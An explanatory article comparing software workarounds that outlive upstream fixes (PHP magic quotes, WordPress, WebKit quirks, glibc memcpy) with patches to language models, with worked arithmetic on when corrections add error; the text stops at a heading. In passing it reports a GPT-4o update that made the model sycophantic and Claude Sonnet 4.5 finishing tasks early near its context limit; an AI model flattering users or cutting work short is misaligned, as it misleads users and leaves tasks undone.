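# Workarounds after an upstream fix, in software libraries and in AI models

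## What counts as a patch, and what does it mean for one to become harmful?

A workaround is code that avoids or offsets a fault in somebody else's software without repairing it. Suppose a programmer builds a calendar application using a library, a ready-made package of code that other programs can call. The library has a bug that makes it return all times one hour early, so a meeting at 15:00 comes back as 14:00. The programmer cannot easily change the library, so they make the application add an hour to each time it receives, and users see 15:00. Later, the library's maintainers fix the bug. The library now returns 15:00, but the unchanged application still adds an hour, so users see 16:00.

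Programmers call the library upstream and the application downstream. Downstream teams write workarounds because upstream repairs can take a long time or never come. *What About Our Bug?* (2025), a study of package maintainers on npm, a large registry of JavaScript code, cites an earlier count for the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora in which upstream developers had fixed only 13.9% of high-severity bugs and the distributions' own maintainers another 13.3%. Adding the hour was therefore reasonable at the time. Engineers use the term anti-pattern for a common remedy that does more harm than good, and workarounds fit the term only if they commonly outlive their bugs and then cause more trouble than they prevented.

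People who build on language models are in a similar position. A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts automatically until the model performs well on examples. Here, the base model is the trained model that somebody applies a correction to, though developers also use the term more narrowly for a model that has had only its first stage of training. Retraining means replacing the base model with a newly trained version, whether the developer trained the old one further or started from scratch.

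In ordinary software, a patch is usually a change to the faulty program itself. The word has been used more broadly for models since at least 2022, when Murty, Manning and colleagues published *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*. The paper gives the example of a model that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative and could misread "The tacos were the bomb". A developer could replace "bomb" with "good" before the model received the text, train the model on more examples, or supply a written rule about how people describe food. All three are patches in the broad sense, which includes any correction for an upstream defect, wherever someone applies it.

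A team can patch a model defect in the prompt, the harness, the weights or the output. A prompt patch adds an instruction to the text that the model receives along with the user's request. The harness is the program around the model that splits up tasks, manages its context (the text it has to work from), calls tools and checks results. A harness patch adds a step where the model tends to fail. A patch to the weights is corrective fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small data set of corrected examples. This training either changes the existing weights or produces an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the others fixed. An output patch is a filter that blocks or rewrites a finished answer. A related technique, constrained decoding, limits the choice of each next piece of text so that the answer fits a given format. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026)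 recommends constrained decoding where a program must read the result.

### Compensating and enforcing patches

Suppose the library mistakenly reported London's summer times in winter time but labelled them correctly, as in "14:00 UTC". The calendar programmer could instead have converted every time to British Summer Time. Before the fix, this conversion changes 14:00 UTC to 15:00. After the fix, the library returns 15:00 already marked as British Summer Time, and the conversion leaves it unchanged.

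Adding an hour is a compensating patch, which shifts the output in the opposite direction to the expected error, whether or not the error is present. Converting to a stated time zone is an enforcing patch, which makes the output meet a condition and does nothing if the output already meets it. Such an operation is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, E(E(x)) = E(x), whereas adding an hour twice shifts the time by two hours. However, an enforcing patch needs more information. If the library had returned a bare "14:00" with no zone, the application would have had nothing to convert from, and adding an hour might have been the only workaround available.

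Both types occur in prompts. Anthropic's standing instructions for its coding tool, Claude Code, used to include the line "default to writing no comments", because older models often wrote incorrect ones. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the replacement tells the model to write code like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". The old line pushes towards fewer comments however many the model would have written, and Anthropic concedes that it was wrong for some requests, such as very complex code that needs a longer explanation. The new line describes a result, but it is still less certain to work than a time-zone conversion, because a model may follow a written instruction only in part.

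An instruction can also spill over onto cases that it was never meant for. Murty and colleagues tested this with T5-large, a small model by today's standards, by placing rules such as "if food is described as weird, then label is negative" in front of each review. Where the rule applied, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 68.7%. Where it did not apply, and the answer should have stayed as it was, it stayed the same in only 63.8% of cases. Their own method separates the decision to apply a patch from its effect:

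Fix(x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's original answer to the input x, c is the patch's condition, q is its consequence, g is the estimated probability that the condition holds, and I is the answer that takes the consequence into account. With this gate, both figures rose to 100% on the same tests. However, the gate depends on the input and the condition, but not on whether f(x) was already right.

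Enforcing patches can also become harmful, because the condition they enforce may be a poor stand-in for correctness. One of the rules in the 2022 paper reads "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". It counts as enforcing because it leaves an answer alone if the answer is already "negative". A crude filter that applied this rule to any review containing the words "two stars" would mislabel a glowing review that says a restaurant has two stars from Michelin. The filter might still be worth having if the model often misread ratings, but once the model reads both ratings and Michelin stars correctly, the filter only adds errors. Enforcing patches are safer than compensating ones when the upstream defect disappears, but only to the extent that the condition they enforce is the right one.

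### The four scores

Telling whether a patch has become harmful requires testing two versions of the model, each with and without the patch. The four scores below are invented, and each is the percentage of test tasks that the system completes correctly.

| Outcome | Old version, no patch | Old version, patched | New version, no patch | New version, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still needed | 70 | 85 | 75 | 88 |
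| Redundant | 70 | 85 | 88 | 88 |
| Harmful | 70 | 85 | 93 | 88 |

In every row, a team that keeps its patch and compares its product before and after the update sees the score rise from 85 to 88, which gives it no cause for alarm. But removing the patch after the update would lose 13 points in the first row, change nothing in the second and gain five in the third. The rows differ in the score of the new version without the patch, which a team has little reason to measure because it doesn't plan to ship that system.

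The two scores for the new version are enough to decide what to do today. The two scores for the old version show whether the patch *became* harmful or had always been so. The update changed the patch's effect by (new patched − new unpatched) − (old patched − old unpatched), which for the harmful row is −5 − 15, or −20 points. In the calendar example, the old version is off by one hour without the patch and correct with it, while the new version is correct without the patch and off by one hour with it. Comparing the patched application before and after the update reveals the problem in this case because the library fix changed only one thing, so no improvement elsewhere could hide the damage.

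It is hard to tell from the patched score alone whether a patch still helps. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a strict set of rules for solving school mathematics problems, which told the model to use only the numbers given and no outside common sense. On a sample of 100 problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88% without the rules and 97% with them, while GPT-5 scored 97% either way. The patched score was the same for both models, but the patch's contribution fell from nine points to zero. Khan describes the rules as detrimental on GPT-5 because, on the full set of 1,317 problems, the model scored 94.00% with them and 96.36% with a plain request to think step by step. But the bare question also scored 94.00%, so by the four-score test the rules were redundant, and the better prompt was a separate reason to replace them. The evidence is thin because Khan ran each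 problem only once per prompt, and the identifier given for GPT-5 contains a date in October 2024, months before OpenAI released that model.

A patch can also become more useful while the overall score stays flat. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. One of their tests, IFBench, measures how exactly a model follows instructions. Its official scorer gives a strict score and a loose one, which is calculated after removing superficial formatting differences. The loose score is roughly what a team would get with an output patch that tidies the formatting, although a scoring rule is only a stand-in for a filter in a live product. GPT-5.5 had a strict score of 64.6% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.7%, but both had a loose score of about 69.7%. A team with such a filter would have seen no change in its results,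 even though the filter's benefit had grown from about five points to nine.

A patch can be called redundant only relative to a particular measurement. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", but that result doesn't show whether the removal affected anything those evaluations don't cover. The company's harness is a clearer case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added steps that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight". A redundant patch of this sort still takes time, money and upkeep, but it does not make the answers worse.

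### How a model update differs from a library fix

A team that distrusts a new version of a library can usually stay on the old one. A team that rents a model from its developer can stay on the old version only until the shutdown date, when requests to it begin to fail. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 22,555 code changes from the software-sharing site GitHub, matched 5,139 of them to announced retirements, and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. After that date, a team that has not kept its old test results can no longer obtain two of the four scores.

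Teams carry most patches over to the new model without re-examining them. In Kim's data, 93% of the moves only renamed the model in the code, and only 8% of the matched changes mentioned altering a prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes this as common practice, based on the assumption that a newer model needs no new prompt. That study used models to grade how well documents answer search queries. In nearly every model family, version changes led to far more lost correct judgements with one grading prompt, EXAM, than with another, UMBRELA, so how much an update breaks depends partly on the prompt. Fine-tuning is an exception because it is tied to the old weights. As Kim notes, replacing the base model invalidates the tuned copy, so the team has to decide again whether to repeat the correction.

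A library fix can change a single line, but a model update changes many behaviours at once, including some that nobody meant to change. Sculley, Holt and colleagues summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, long before current language models. They also described a machine-learning version of the calendar problem, in which a model learns from a signal that is consistently wrong and then performs worse when somebody silently corrects it. They warned that when one model learns to correct another, improving either one can make the whole system worse.

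Xu and Wu measured how a single model update can improve some answers and worsen others. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points; 17% of the problems improved reliably and 6% got reliably worse. All nine of their comparisons showed both gains and losses. Researchers call an answer that was right under the old model and wrong under the new one a negative flip, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the rate of such flips as a share of the answers that the old model got right. A patch targets a particular behaviour, which can get worse even when the average score rises.

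No one downstream receives a full list of what changed, either. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets an update* (2025) noted that, as usual, there was no official changelog. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later said that the company often tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them, that each of these had looked beneficial alone, and that its release notes had said too little. OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem, so even a complete list of the adjustments would not have shown their effects. Developers publish partial guides. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* mentions "a handful" of changed defaults, and its *Prompting Claude Opus 5* covers the behaviours that "most often require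 tuning". The Opus 5 guide also advises users to retest any prompt workarounds for reading images that they had tuned for earlier models, because these "might no longer be needed". The caution is justified because Anthropic cannot know what each customer's workaround does.

Finally, retraining may shrink a defect without removing it, whereas the time library is never an hour early again once its maintainers have fixed it. A model that used to fail on a question four times in five may now fail two times in five. That would count as a reliable improvement under Xu and Wu's method, but a user would still experience it as a fault. Suppose that a defect spoiled 30 of every 100 answers before retraining and spoils 10 afterwards. A compensating patch that acts on all 100 answers now has 10 to correct instead of 30, and it can disturb 90 sound answers instead of 70.

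## How does a workaround for a library bug cause trouble after the bug is fixed?

Two well-documented bugs similar to the calendar bug involve the backslash. PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers, used to have a feature called magic quotes. When a visitor submitted a form, PHP put a backslash before every apostrophe, quotation mark and backslash in the text, so "O'Reilly" reached the program as "O\'Reilly". A database reads an apostrophe after a backslash as part of the name rather than the end of it. Without the backslash, an attacker could type an apostrophe followed by a database command and get the database to run it, which is called SQL injection.

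Magic quotes were a deliberate feature, but they spoiled any text that did not go straight into a database. A page that greeted visitors by name would print "Hello, O\\'Reilly". The usual remedy was a function that removes one layer of backslashes, and its manual page, PHP's *stripslashes*, gives the display of form data as an example of when to use it:

```php
$text = stripslashes($_POST['text']);  // undo magic quotes
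echo $text;
```

PHP's developers discouraged the use of magic quotes starting in version 5.3 and removed them in version 5.4, according to PHP's *What are Magic Quotes*. The table shows what the first line of the program does to two pieces of text before and after the removal.

| Visitor types | PHP 5.3 passes on | Program shows | PHP 5.4 passes on | Program shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `O'Reilly` | `O\'Reilly` | `O'Reilly` | `O'Reilly` | `O'Reilly` |
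| `C:\new` | `C:\\new` | `C:\new` | `C:\new` | `C:new` |

The leftover call is a compensating patch, because it removes a layer of backslashes whether or not PHP has added one. It does no damage to text without backslashes, which is nearly all text, so a site could run for years before somebody typed a Windows file path and the call removed its backslashes.

PHP's manual also offered a more careful version. The example in PHP's *get-magic-quotes-gpc.xml* (2014) first checks whether magic quotes are on and strips the backslashes only if they are. When Olson (2008), in *Request for Comments*, proposed phasing out magic quotes, he wanted to keep the checking function and have it return "false", so that programmers could still write code that ran on several versions of PHP. The function remained for some years, but according to PHP.Watch's *get_magic_quotes_gpc*, PHP 8.0 removed it, and a program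 that still calls it stops with an error. The error is a nuisance, but it alerts the programmer, whereas code that strips backslashes without checking loses characters silently.

Even code that checked PHP's magic quotes setting before removing backslashes could fail if the backslashes came from somewhere else. WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, is written in PHP and adds its own backslashes so that plugins (add-ons by other programmers) receive the same data on every server. Lambert (2010), in *wp_magic_quotes makes me sad panda*, described upgrading from WordPress 2.7 to 3.0.1 and finding extra backslashes in a plugin. The plugin had checked PHP's setting and correctly found that magic quotes were off, so it did not remove the backslashes that WordPress had added.

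### Doubled backslashes in WordPress

WordPress had a related problem with the functions that save posts and other data. These functions expected text with added backslashes and removed one layer before saving, so if a plugin passed in ordinary text, its real backslashes disappeared. Plugin authors who knew about this added a layer of backslashes first. In 2012 a developer with the username alexkingorg argued in *Remove stripslashes from API functions* that the behaviour was effectively a bug, since few programmers would think to add the backslashes and nobody had documented the need to. Another developer warned that if the functions stopped removing backslashes, plugins that already added them correctly would end up with extra ones.

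WordPress's developers made the change in early 2013, in the development version. They reasoned that most plugins had never added the backslashes and would now start to work properly. Soon a user reported that "it's" had become "it\\'s" in a post, and traced the fault to a plugin for displaying program code. The plugin's author explained that it had been doing things correctly, in three steps:

1. The plugin removed the backslashes from the text that WordPress gave it.
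2. It edited the text.
3. It put the backslashes back, and WordPress removed them when it saved the post.

After the change, WordPress passed along text without added backslashes, so the first step had nothing to remove. The third step still added a layer of backslashes, which WordPress no longer removed.

In another plugin, the error grew. Each time somebody saved the same text, the plugin added a backslash before the apostrophe and before every existing backslash. The text had one backslash after the first save, three after the second and seven after the third. After n saves it would have 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023 after ten. The calendar error stays at one hour because the application corrects each time value only once, but each save here started from the damaged output of the previous one.

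In WordPress' *Slashing (in)sanity* (2013), the developers acknowledged that the change had caused trouble for "quite a few plugins" and asked plugin authors for examples. They then reversed it before the next release. alexkingorg objected that most existing uses of the functions were wrong, so the fix would help more people than it hurt, and that authors careful enough to have added the backslashes would also be careful enough to update their plugins. ryan, the lead developer on the change, replied that too many plugins passed form data straight into these functions and called the result "mass carnage". The code-display plugin's author had already adapted it to the fix and had to undo that work.

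### Browsers and websites

A workaround written for one program can also cause trouble when a different program is fixed. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, used to send some browsers a file of display rules called KHTMLFixes to work around bugs in KHTML, an engine for drawing web pages. WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, began as an offshoot of KHTML, and MediaWiki sent the file to WebKit browsers too. According to *MediaWiki workaround* (2009), a fix to WebKit then caused the old rules to break sites like Wikipedia.

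MediaWiki's developers had deleted the file a month earlier. It was more than five years old, and the developer who deleted it saw no difference in two browsers whether it loaded or not. Even before the WebKit correction made matters worse, the file caused display errors in WebKit on pages that used the newer HTML 5 standard. But deleting it didn't help the many other sites that ran old copies of MediaWiki nobody was going to update.

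WebKit's developers therefore added a workaround for MediaWiki's workaround. When one of them proposed removing it in 2016, a reviewer objected on WebKit's bug tracker (WebKit, 2016) that 47 of the top 200 MediaWiki users had still been running version 1.5 or older in 2012. Niwa finally removed it in *Changeset 242780 in webkit* (2019), on the grounds that Google's Chrome had worked without it for six years. WebKit's workaround had lasted almost a decade, about twice as long as MediaWiki's developers had kept the file before deleting it.

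Browser makers also write workarounds for faults in particular websites. Here the website is upstream, because the browser has to use whatever the site sends. WebKit's developers call these workarounds quirks, and their documentation mentions equivalents in Firefox, Opera and DuckDuckGo. One type of quirk changes the user agent, the text a browser sends to identify itself. Some sites send different code to different browsers, so a less common browser may get better results by identifying itself as a popular one.

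WebKitGTK, a version of WebKit for Linux, used to have workarounds, called quirks, that identified it as Chrome to YouTube and as Firefox to Google's other sites. In GNOME's *Call for testing*, a developer told users that they could avoid recent faults on YouTube and Google's account pages by switching the quirks off. The next release no longer applied them to those two sites. The developer did not explain what had changed, but a likely cause is that Google had begun to send code to Chrome and Firefox that did not work in WebKitGTK.

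Other quirks become useless but do no harm. Dubost (2022), who works on WebKit at Apple, removed one that stripped quotation marks from font names, noting that Google had "probably" changed how it wrote the names in its pages. The fonts worked just as well with the quirk switched off. An enforcing patch should behave this way, since removing quotation marks from a name that has none leaves it unchanged.

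A quirk can also hinder the upstream fix. In a talk to WebKit contributors, Dubost (2023) said that one problem with quirks is that they block websites that want to change. If a browser overrides part of a site's behaviour, the site's owners may be unable to correct that part until the browser makers remove the quirk.

### Code that relies on the old behaviour

In each of these cases, somebody noticed a defect and wrote code to deal with it. Programs can also break after an upstream change because they depend on behaviour their authors never noticed. A well-known example involves glibc, the C language's standard library on most Linux systems. Its function memcpy copies a block of data from one place in memory to another. Under the specification, the two places must not overlap, and C has a separate function, memmove, for cases where they do.

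Suppose memory holds the letters ABCD and a program uses memcpy to move BCD one place to the left. If the function copies the first letter first, the memory changes from ABCD to BBCD, then BCCD and finally BCDD, which is correct. If it copies the last letter first, the memory changes to ABDD, then ADDD and finally DDDD, because C and B are overwritten before they are copied. The real function moves larger pieces at a time, but the order matters for the same reason.

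The traditional memcpy copied data starting from the lowest memory address, so programmers who used it on overlapping data often got the right result. In 2010, users of Fedora, a version of Linux, received a faster memcpy that copied in a different order on some processors. In *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*, JCHuynh (2010) reported distorted music on a site that used Flash, Adobe's plug-in for sound and video. The developers of glibc, the library that contains memcpy, answered that Flash was at fault for using memcpy on overlapping data. In *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, De Goede (2010) considered them "technically" entirely correct, but pointed out that users still had a broken plug-in.

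Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought being technically correct was not enough. In *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas*, Torvalds (2011) asked the library's developers to make memcpy handle overlapping data, because people had tested existing programs only with the old behaviour. He admitted making the same mistake in Git, his own program for tracking changes to code.

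Both versions of memcpy met the specification, so the glibc developers had not fixed a bug, and Flash contained no workaround for one. Flash's dependence on the old behaviour is an example of Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright of Google: with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, regardless of what is documented. A bug is also an observable behaviour, so fixing one can break programs whose developers never knew about it. The four-score test cannot detect this kind of dependence, because there is no patch to remove. Adobe instead needed to replace the call to memcpy with a call to memmove.

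WordPress plugins depended on the added backslashes in two ways. Some removed them or added them back, as described above. Others put form data directly into database commands, and the backslashes happened to protect them from SQL injection. In the discussion that alexkingorg started, ryan guessed that if WordPress stopped adding backslashes to form data, it would "probably 90% get away with it", with SQL injection in the remaining 10%. *The Road to Magic Quotes Sanity*, ryan's earlier proposal for phasing them out, is still open after some 15 years, so WordPress still imitates a feature that PHP dropped long ago.

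### How common are these faults?

Individual cases show that a leftover workaround can cause a fault, but not how often this happens. In *An empirical study on downstream workarounds for cross-project bugs* (2017), Ding, Ma and colleagues started with 271 pairs of linked bug reports from scientific Python, a group of free libraries for research and data analysis. In each pair, one report described a bug in an upstream project, such as the numerical library NumPy, and the other described the trouble it caused downstream. Two of the researchers read all the downstream reports and found workarounds for 60 of the bugs, or 22%.

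That share looks low next to an earlier survey they cite by Ma and colleagues, in which 89.3% of respondents said they write a temporary workaround when a bug comes from another project. But the survey asked what developers usually do, while the count covers what they did about particular bugs. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out workarounds that developers didn't mention in their reports.

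Upstream developers had fixed 51 of the 60 bugs. For those bugs, the median workaround changed 26 lines of code and the median fix changed 36. The difference was statistically significant, but the sizes overlapped considerably. The middle half of the workarounds ranged from 10 to 45 lines, and the middle half of the fixes from 19 to 105. In 43 of the 51 cases, the downstream developers took a different approach from the upstream developers.

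In the other eight, the workaround and the fix had the same design. One of these involved Astropy, a library for astronomy, and SunPy, which builds on it to analyse images of the sun. The developers of both projects added a call to the same function, which sets the limits of an image's colour scale only if they aren't already set. The second call therefore does nothing, and the error isn't corrected twice.

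The trouble also depends on the type of bug. In 39 of the 60 cases, the upstream function could not handle a certain kind of input, and in only six did it return a wrong result. A program can shift a wrong result back to the right one, but it cannot do this if the function crashes. Ding and colleagues found four common patterns, which covered 37 of the workarounds. The last column of the table is an inference from their examples, because they did not follow the workarounds after the fixes.

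| Pattern | Number | Example | Probable effect if left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different function | 10 | ObsPy switched to another NumPy function because the first one crashed | The replacement keeps working |
| Use the faulty function only where it works | 15 | SciPy stopped several threads from using a NumPy function at once | Slower than necessary, unless limited to old versions |
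| Change the input | 9 | Pyhrf converted 1-bit images to 8-bit ones before opening them | An unnecessary conversion |
| Convert the output | 3 | Clair turned integers back into dates | None, if the values are already dates |

Only the last pattern, with three cases, resembles adding an hour to a wrong time, and even Clair's workaround is an enforcing patch. This suggests that double corrections were rare in the sample. The more common risk was an unneeded limit. SymPy, an algebra library, had such a limit because NumPy accepted only a certain number of arguments. SymPy's developers left a comment in the code to remove the limit if NumPy ever lifted its restriction.

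Ding and colleagues also point out that a workaround can be worth keeping after the fix, because many users still run old versions of the upstream library. In the SciPy example, NumPy's developers had already fixed their function, but SciPy's developers added the workaround because SciPy still supported versions of NumPy without the fix. They applied it only to those versions, after one of them asked that it not slow down people with a newer NumPy. A workaround therefore becomes obsolete when support for the last faulty version ends, which may be years after the fix.

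For *When APIs are Intentionally Bypassed*, Lamothe and Shang (2020) read 400 popular posts about workarounds on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found 347 relevant. In 159 of these, the programmer had a problem while the program was running, and in 150 the library lacked something the programmer wanted. They then searched projects that used five Java libraries for three patterns: extending a library's functions, copying its data to process it separately, and loading two versions of it at once. They checked 150 candidates by hand and judged 80 to be real workarounds.

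In one of Lamothe and Shang's examples, a workaround did outlast the bug. Log4j2, a library for recording what a program does, had a bug in how it recorded errors, so one project loaded the older Log4j as well. Log4j2's developers later fixed the bug, but the project kept its workaround "for unknown reasons". They do not report that keeping it caused any fault.

The third study, *How do Programmers Fix Bugs as Workarounds* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), covers a wider range of remedies. It analysed 200 bug reports from 81 Apache Software Foundation projects, all of which developers had closed with the label "workaround". The problem lay in another project in 40% of the reports, and in the environment, such as the operating system, in 23.5%. The most common remedy, also at 23.5%, was to change the project's own settings. In 5% of cases, developers went back to an older version of a library.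 If nobody reverses that change, the project also misses every later improvement to the library, although this kind of workaround can't correct the same problem twice.

None of the three studies measured how often a leftover workaround causes a fault. Yan and colleagues leave it to future work to study whether developers remove workarounds after a fix. It therefore remains unproven that software workarounds are an anti-pattern.

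### Why leftovers go unnoticed and spread

Data is lacking partly because a leftover workaround may damage only rare inputs. nacin, another WordPress developer, recalled that the project had removed the backslash handling from a different group of functions a few years before the 2013 change and that "no one even blinked". He also asked how many people have backslashes before quotation marks in everyday text. The earlier change may have done no damage, or too little for anyone to report.

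Downstream developers may also not know that the upstream bug has been fixed. Ding and colleagues point out that these developers have to follow the upstream project's progress themselves, which adds to their work. Keeping track of fixes is even harder for browser makers, because the websites they deal with publish no list of changes. Dubost admitted in the talk that WebKit's developers do not always know when a site has fixed its fault.

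After a few years, developers may no longer know why a workaround exists. Dubost (2023) explained in *Document Quirks.cpp with original bugs* that repeated rewriting of WebKit's code had made it hard to trace a quirk to its origin and work out how to retest it. His remedy was to put the number of the original bug report next to each quirk. Without that information, deleting the code looks riskier than leaving it alone, because the developer can see the drawbacks of keeping it but not what deleting it might break.

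Copying spreads workarounds to projects whose developers did not investigate the bug. When a NumPy bug affected Dask, a library for large computations, a Dask developer found that the machine-learning library scikit-learn had already worked around it, and Dask copied the workaround. This saved time, but both projects then had to notice when the workaround was no longer necessary. A workaround posted on Stack Overflow can reach far more projects, and it may stay online long after the bug is fixed.

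Coding assistants, language models that write and edit programs, can also spread old workarounds. They are trained on public code and answers, where a workaround may appear many times but the fact that it is no longer needed may appear only once, in the library's release notes. An assistant whose training ended before the fix has no information about it unless it looks up the current documentation. Even a newer assistant may repeat the workaround because it is so common in its training data.

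## Under what conditions does a correction add more error than it removes?

Case histories of software workarounds don't establish how often a leftover workaround does harm, but arithmetic can show when it will. The fix in the calendar example removed the whole defect. Retraining a model may remove only part of one, so a leftover patch may still correct some errors, and it helps overall only if it removes more error than it adds.

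### Subtracting a fixed error

Suppose a model predicts how long deliveries will take, and its predictions are 10 minutes too long on average. A company that uses the model subtracts 10 minutes from every prediction. The developer then retrains the model, and its predictions are now 4 minutes too long on average. If the company keeps subtracting 10, its corrected predictions will be 6 minutes too short on average, so it would do better without the correction.

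In general, let b₀ be the old model's average error, which the patch subtracts, and b₁ the new model's average error. A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and truth. It equals the square of the average error plus s², the variance, which measures how widely individual errors scatter around their average. Subtracting the same number from every prediction does not change the scatter, so the new model's mean squared error is:

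Without the patch: b₁² + s²

With the patch: (b₁ − b₀)² + s²

Change caused by the patch: b₀² − 2b₀b₁

The patch does harm when this change is positive, which happens when b₁ is less than half of b₀. This is the half-defect rule: a patch that subtracts all of the old error becomes harmful once the defect has shrunk by more than half. The table applies the rule to the delivery example and omits s² because it is the same in both columns.

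| New average error (minutes) | Squared, without patch | Squared, with patch | Effect of patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 4 | Helps |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | Helps |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | None |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | Harms |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | Harms |
| −3 | 9 | 169 | Harms |

In the last row, the defect has changed sign. The retrained model predicts times that are 3 minutes too short, and the patch makes them 13 minutes too short. A patch of this kind always increases the error once the sign has changed, however small the new defect is.

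As in the four-score table, an overall improvement can hide the harm a patch does. Suppose the old model's errors had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the new model's errors have a standard deviation of 15 minutes and average zero. With the patch still in place, the product's mean squared error falls from 400 to 325, but removing the patch would lower it to 225.

The threshold of one half also applies when a defect affects only some answers. If a time library returned some times an hour early and the rest correctly, adding an hour to every time would fix the early ones but make the correct ones an hour late. This would reduce the total error only if more than half of the times were early.

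A cautious company could subtract only part of the error, such as 5 minutes instead of 10. The patch would then add more error than it removed only if the model's average error fell below 2.5 minutes. But the predictions would stay 5 minutes too long until the developer improved the model.

The company must also estimate the old error from limited past deliveries, and any mistake in the estimate affects every later prediction. This adds s²/n to the expected change, where s is the old model's scatter and n is the number of deliveries. With a scatter of 20 minutes and 16 past deliveries, it adds 25, and the patch becomes harmful on average when the new error falls below 6.25 minutes rather than 5. If the defect were only 2 minutes, the company would need more than 100 deliveries before the patch was worth applying even to the old model.

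Climate scientists have a similar problem when they measure a climate model's error in past years and subtract it from projections of the future. Maurer, Das and Cayan (2013), in *Errors in climate model daily precipitation and temperature output*, proposed an index for judging whether this is safe:

R = |B_P − B_B| / [(|B_P| + |B_B|) / 2]

B_B is the average error in the base period, which the correction uses, and B_P is the error in the period scientists apply it to. Maurer and colleagues interpret an R above 1 as a sign that the correction is more likely to degrade the results than improve them. This test is looser than the half-defect rule, because when the error shrinks, R passes 1 only if less than a third of it is left. R is also the same, about 0.67, whether the error falls from 4 to 2 or rises from 2 to 4, although subtracting the old error would gain nothing in the first case and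 halve the error in the second. Maurer and colleagues wanted this symmetry because they drew both periods from the historical record.

One study compared four climate models with observations of the United States from 1950 to 1999. On average, four randomly chosen years were often enough to estimate the error, and 12 gave more confidence that the correction would work. Each model stayed the same throughout, so the test covers a change of years but not a change of model.

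### Detecting and repairing faults

Many patches change only the answers that look faulty. An output filter works this way, and so does a second request that asks a model to check an answer and rewrite it if necessary. Five quantities determine whether such a patch is worthwhile:

- p, the defect rate, is the share of answers that are faulty without the patch.
- r, the catch rate, is the share of faulty answers that the patch repairs.
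- V is the value of a repair.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of sound answers that the patch spoils.
- H is the harm done by spoiling one.

The average benefit per answer is p·r·V − (1 − p)·f·H. Suppose the patch repairs 90% of faulty answers (r = 0.9) and spoils 2% of sound ones (f = 0.02), and that V and H are equal. The table shows the effect on 1,000 answers.

| Defect rate | Faulty answers repaired | Sound answers spoiled | Net gain |
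|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| 2.2% | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| 1% | 9 | about 20 | about −11 |

The patch is equally accurate in every row, but with a better model there are fewer defects for it to repair and more correct answers for it to spoil. The patch breaks even at a defect rate of f·H / (r·V + f·H), which here is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%.

The threshold depends heavily on V and H. If a repair does ten times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the patch breaks even at a defect rate of only 0.22%. This could be true of a filter that blocks dangerous advice about medicines and occasionally withholds a harmless answer. If a false alarm does ten times as much harm as a repair does good, the threshold rises to 18%.

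*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to language models, giving equal weight to each repaired answer and each spoiled one. A model that is right 75% of the time gives three right answers for every wrong one, so a correction step reduces error only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times. A step that spoils more than one in 19 of that model's right answers therefore adds more error than it removes, even if it repairs every wrong answer.

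In one experiment, two small language models solved the same 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with a worked solution from the other model. The last column is calculated from Reitich's counts with the formula above.

| Model answering | Right alone | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right with the other's solution | Break-even defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% | 41% |
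| Mistral | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% | 6.7% |

Mistral's solutions would have helped Llama 3.2 only if it had been wrong on more than 41% of the problems, and it was wrong on 16%. Mistral gained a great deal, but a better version of Mistral that was wrong on fewer than 7% of the problems would do worse with the same help, if the two rates stayed the same. The two rows don't isolate the effect of the starting score, because Mistral's solutions were also much worse than Llama's.

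Reitich also reanalysed a 2024 experiment in which Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong initially, so GPT-4 corrected at most nine and must have spoiled between eight and 17. When the researchers had GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew were wrong, the number of right answers rose to 195.

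If nothing is wrong, a reviewing step can only add errors. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the request also included supporting material from Mistral, the model broke 100.

### When the rates themselves change

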